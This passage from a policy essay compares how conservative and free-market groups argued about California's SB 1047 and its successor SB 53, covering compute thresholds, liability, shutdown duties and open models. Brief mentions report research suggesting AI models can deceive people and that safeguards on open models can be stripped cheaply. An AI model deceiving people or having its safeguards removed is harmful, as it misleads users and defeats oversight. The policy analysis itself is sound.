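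By the reasoning in FAI's May 2024 post, SB 53 is a much better bill than SB 1047. It keeps the reporting that FAI called sensible and the whistleblower protections that FAI praised, and it drops most of what FAI attacked. But it is still a state law, which counts against it because FAI preferred that Congress act. This comparison is an inference from the 2024 post, not FAI's stated position on SB 53.

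Hammond now also directs FAI's AI policy, according to its profile *Samuel Hammond*, so an FAI statement on the subject today would be better evidence of his views than the unsigned post is.

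## How other right-leaning groups argued about the bill

The Heritage Foundation, the R Street Institute, NetChoice and scholars at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) criticized SB 1047. Some shared Hammond's worry about state AI laws, but most rejected the idea he put first, that the government should oversee a few developers because their models are so large. FAI accepted the compute threshold, which put it closer to Hammond than any of these groups were.

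Heritage, R Street and AEI are think tanks. Heritage is conservative, and its membership appeal invokes "America's Founding principles". R Street and AEI favor free markets. NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies, so it had its members' interests to defend.

### The falling price of computing

In June 2024, ten people, most of them from free-market groups, asked Wiener and the Legislature to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. The International Center for Law & Economics published the letter, and its director of innovation policy signed it alongside Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Adam Thierer of R Street and others. They argued that a company whose model crossed the threshold would be "regulated in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a model six months later and escape regulation because computing had become cheaper, a result they called "nonsensical".

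The arithmetic behind the complaint is sound. Suppose cloud computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations and a company trains a model with 1.5×10^26 operations. The run costs $150 million, so the bill covers the model. A year later the price has fallen to 60 cents, and a second company trains a model of the same size for $90 million. The bill does not cover this model because it cost less than $100 million. The first model stays covered because the bill used the market price at the start of training. At 60 cents, a run would need about 1.67×10^26 operations to cost $100 million, and at 10 cents it would need 10^27.

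Six months is too short for most cases, though. If prices fall by 40 percent a year, they fall by about 23 percent in six months, so only a run that originally cost less than about $129 million would drop below the threshold that quickly. "In perpetuity" is also too strong. Under the redraft that the California Assembly's privacy committee considered on 18 June, a developer had to file annual certificates only while its model remained in use or available. A company could end the duty by retiring the model, although that would be hard with an open model that others had already downloaded.

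The cost test was meant to exempt companies like the second one. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the Legislature added the test because cheaper computing would otherwise have brought smaller companies under the bill. The exemption leaves a safety gap, since the second model may be just as dangerous as the first. The committee's staff wrote that the Legislature might have to change the dollar figure if cheap models of that size proved capable of critical harms. The state agency could have revised the compute threshold but not the cost test.

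The objection applies to Hammond's theses as well as to the bill, since his $100 million floor would also exempt the second company.

R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* predicts the opposite, that more small companies will cross the threshold as computing becomes more affordable. But the bill has a cost test, so cheaper computing takes models out of its scope. This is also the assumption in the letter signed by R Street's Thierer.

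### State permission and kill switches

R Street objected more broadly that the bill required "permission from the state at every turn". The committee's staff replied that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". Developers would have assessed their own models and decided whether they could release them, and the Attorney General could have sued developers who broke the law.

R Street had a better case against one of the committee's own amendments. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor before releasing a covered model, and the Frontier Model Division would have accredited the auditors. Such a certificate is close to a permit, even if a private firm issues it. The final bill required an annual audit of the developer's compliance with its safety protocol.

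Two of R Street's other claims do not match the bill's text. R Street wrote that the division could use a "kill switch" at its sole discretion, but the bill required developers to be able to shut down their own models and left compulsory shutdowns to the courts. It also wrote that developers who guessed wrong about a model's safety could be tried for perjury. Brookings pointed out that a perjury conviction in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified.

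NetChoice's *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* also warns that nobody would develop open models if competitors could shut down their work. The bill gave competitors no such power. But critics had some reason to be confused about open models, because the June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies "controlled by a developer" in one clause and applied it to "a covered model" without qualification in another. The Legislature did not fix this until the final amendments.

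NetChoice preferred enforcement of existing laws. It listed federal rules on health care, lending and schools that already apply to AI, and it cited the prosecution of a man who used a fake recording of President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters. That case shows that existing law can punish an impersonator afterward, but it is much less reassuring about an attack that kills thousands of people, because prosecution would not undo the deaths.

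NetChoice also wanted targeted updates to those laws, for example on AI-generated abuse material. Hammond, by contrast, wanted to loosen existing rules in most sectors.

R Street and NetChoice also signed a letter asking Newsom for a veto, dated the day before the Assembly vote. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) described its signatories, who included the Bay Area Council and the Chamber of Progress, as coming "from across the ideological spectrum". They granted that Wiener had amended the bill in good faith but said it still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They called the harms it addressed "entirely theoretical" and complained that cloud contracts vary too much for anyone to determine an average market price. The committee's redraft had at least partly addressed the pricing problem by letting developers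 make their own reasonable assessment of the cost.

Hammond took the danger of AI-assisted weapons seriously and thought use-based regulation reached too far. Mowshowitz took this argument further in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, warning that regulating every use naturally leads to universal surveillance. None of these groups answered that objection when they criticized SB 1047.

### Open models

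The June letter's signatories acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model. They feared "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier", because developers would be liable for what other people did with their models.

The committee's staff supplied some of the best evidence for this. Under their redraft, a developer remained responsible for a modified copy of its model until someone had fine-tuned it with at least 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the main compute threshold. The staff doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training. They noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behavior after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or small pieces of text, while GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, or 65 million times as many.

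Brookings added that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that openly releasing a dangerous model was not reasonable care. The article defended the bill on this point by arguing that ordinary negligence law might lead to the same result without SB 1047.

Hammond's position falls between the two sides. He expected future frontier models to become too dangerous to release openly, so he might have accepted losing open models at the frontier as long as the law didn't restrict ordinary ones.

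### Heritage and the large technology companies

The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), which first appeared in *Compact* magazine on 12 June, accuses the bill's supporters of helping powerful companies stifle competition. It argues that the threshold's original performance clause could have covered almost anyone, and that the new cost test is insufficient because reporting duties would still burden "developers with meager resources".

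The argument that the bill favored large companies is hard to sustain if it refers to direct costs, because a developer with meager resources cannot spend $100 million on a training run. It is stronger when applied to startups that build on open models such as Meta's Llama. If liability made Meta stop releasing them, the startups would lose their cheapest alternative to large companies' closed models. But Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which would be odd if it favored them.

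The article also gives the threshold in operations per second, when it was a total for the whole training run. It suggests that GPT-4 had reached the threshold, but Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, cited an estimate for GPT-4 that works out to 2.1×10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold.

This is the clearest conflict between Hammond and another group on the right. He had written a month earlier that tests and disclosures for $100 million training runs were not regulatory capture. Heritage also denied that a model's size makes it dangerous and wanted rules about how people use it. The two agreed more on state legislation. Heritage counted more than 400 AI bills in over 40 states and doubted that lawmakers could make informed judgments about them. Hammond worried that the resulting laws would be incompatible.

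### AEI before and after the veto

Will Rinehart of AEI wrote about the bill on 9 September, while it was on its way to Newsom. His main concern was the duty to take "reasonable care". He quoted an online commenter who applied the Hand formula, a test from American negligence law that requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident it would prevent multiplied by the loss. The commenter reasoned that if AI had a 10 percent chance of destroying a world economy worth $100 trillion, the law would demand precautions costing up to $10 trillion.

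The example assumes that one precaution would remove the whole risk. A test that lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would justify spending $100 billion, which is still absurd for a company. But the commenter conceded that nobody would be left to sue after such a disaster. For the $500 million harms named in the bill, a precaution that lowered the risk by one percentage point would justify spending $5 million, which a company that can pay for a covered model could afford.

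Chilson made a more practical objection when he signed a later petition against the bill. He expected companies to protect themselves in court by copying one another's safety practices, which would discourage anyone from trying better ones. In response to complaints about the standard, Brookings argued that AI developers already owe reasonable care under existing law, so the bill mostly clarified what that meant for them.

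Rinehart also argued that a mandatory shutdown mechanism raised problems under the First Amendment, and that if the models were so dangerous, the federal government should regulate them. He had reservations about the new agreements that gave the federal AI Safety Institute early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but he thought them far better than SB 1047. In his theses, Hammond also favored federal oversight, but he wanted binding requirements for the largest labs, while those agreements were voluntary.

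In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, AEI's John Bailey (2024) welcomed the veto and compared the bill's liability rules to penalizing carmakers for accidents. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, since American courts do hold carmakers liable when a defective design causes a crash. But Bailey was more receptive to safety concerns than most of the bill's critics. He cited research suggesting that models can deceive people, and called for more safety research and greater transparency, especially for open models. This is fairly close to Hammond's case for disclosure, except that Bailey did not say the law should require it.

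### Dean Ball

Dean Ball engaged with the bill's details more closely than any of these groups. He was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. *Dean Ball*, a short biography from the Federation of American Scientists, lists that post alongside his FAI fellowship, so he was not entirely an outsider to FAI.

Ball had hoped the August amendments would produce a workable compromise, but they disappointed him. He thought the new Board of Frontier Models was the old division under another name, because its guidelines would become rules in practice even without legal force. The board had a smaller role than the division, but Ball was right that voluntary guidance can matter in court, where a jury has to decide what a careful developer would have done.

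Ball's strongest legal point concerned the safety protocols. As he read Anthropic's proposed amendments, a developer's liability for a disaster would have depended largely on the quality of its protocol. In the final text, that quality was only one of the things a court could consider. Ball feared that the result would be close to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. He probably overstated this, because a developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, though it would have been less certain in advance about how much care was enough.

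He also objected that nearly every model could be tricked into giving instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But instructions alone would not have met the bill's definition of a critical harm.

Several of Ball's other objections also implied that this was work for the federal government. The bill required developers to give the Attorney General unredacted safety protocols, which might contain classified information about weapons from tests done with federal agencies. The board needed experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Ball asked why a state should be recruiting them. He thought annual audits might be a good idea eventually but wanted the federal government to oversee the new auditing market. Hammond's national security case for oversight also supports a federal role.

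Ball wrote that public policy should "react to known facts", but Hammond wanted the government to monitor the frontier labs while the facts were still uncertain.

Ball also worked with Brian Chau and Van Lindberg on an alternative, a draft federal bill to preempt state laws like Wiener's. Chau presented it in *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, a post on From the New World. Under the bill, courts would have presumed that a user who misused a model was responsible for the harm, unless the user could show that the model had failed. States would have kept their power over fraud, deepfakes and the use of AI in particular industries. Such a law would have prevented the patchwork Hammond warned about, but the outline Chau published does not require any of the testing that Hammond wanted for the largest models.

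In September 2025, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quoted Ball on SB 53, the narrower bill that followed SB 1047. He doubted that disclosures about biological risks would do much for public trust, but said this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". After Newsom signed SB 53, Ball proposed a federal law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He had come to think there was enough real-world evidence that frontier models could help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology to justify "modest policy action".

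Ball's proposal built on SB 53. Developers that spent enough on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks, and states could not pass certain kinds of new AI laws, including disclosure mandates, for three years. The proposal is much closer to Hammond's 2024 theses than anything Ball had written about SB 1047 was. The main differences from the theses are that Ball used research spending instead of compute to determine which developers were covered and let them choose their own safety measures.

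By then he had also returned to FAI. In August 2025, after he had worked on AI policy at the White House, FAI announced that he would "rejoin the team" (*Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow*, 2025). He also became a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation. He was to start at OpenAI on 6 July 2026 and stay on at FAI as a non-resident senior fellow (Graves and Bodach, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026).

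### Who signed the letters

Neither FAI nor Hammond signed the June or August letter. Chilson also signed the *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto, as did other staff of the Abundance Institute and staff of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Libertas Institute. It had 228 signatures by mid-September 2024 and was still collecting more, but FAI and Hammond were not on it. The Assembly committee's June analysis does not list FAI as a registered opponent. The Chamber of Progress does list it as an opponent, oddly under the heading "Industry Groups".

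The missing signatures are weak evidence of anyone's opinion. Ball, for example, had opposed the bill from the start but signed none of the three letters.

### Positions compared

Blank cells mark points on which there is no known public position.

| Group or author | Compute thresholds | State authority | Open-source liability | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 2024 theses | Favored as a temporary measure | States should avoid a patchwork | | |
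| FAI, May 2024 | Accepted | Preferred Congress | Opposed | |
| June coalition letter | Objected to the compute and cost test | California would be an outlier | Opposed | |
| R Street Institute | Called the threshold arbitrary | | Opposed | Urged it |
| Heritage Foundation | Denied that size makes a model dangerous | Doubted lawmakers could judge so many bills | | |
| NetChoice | Called the cost test unworkable | Accepted narrow updates to state law | Opposed | Urged it |
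| Rinehart | | Federal matter if the danger is real | | |
| Bailey | | | Opposed liability for misuse generally | Welcomed it |
| Ball | Later preferred a spending trigger | Preferred federal action | Opposed | |
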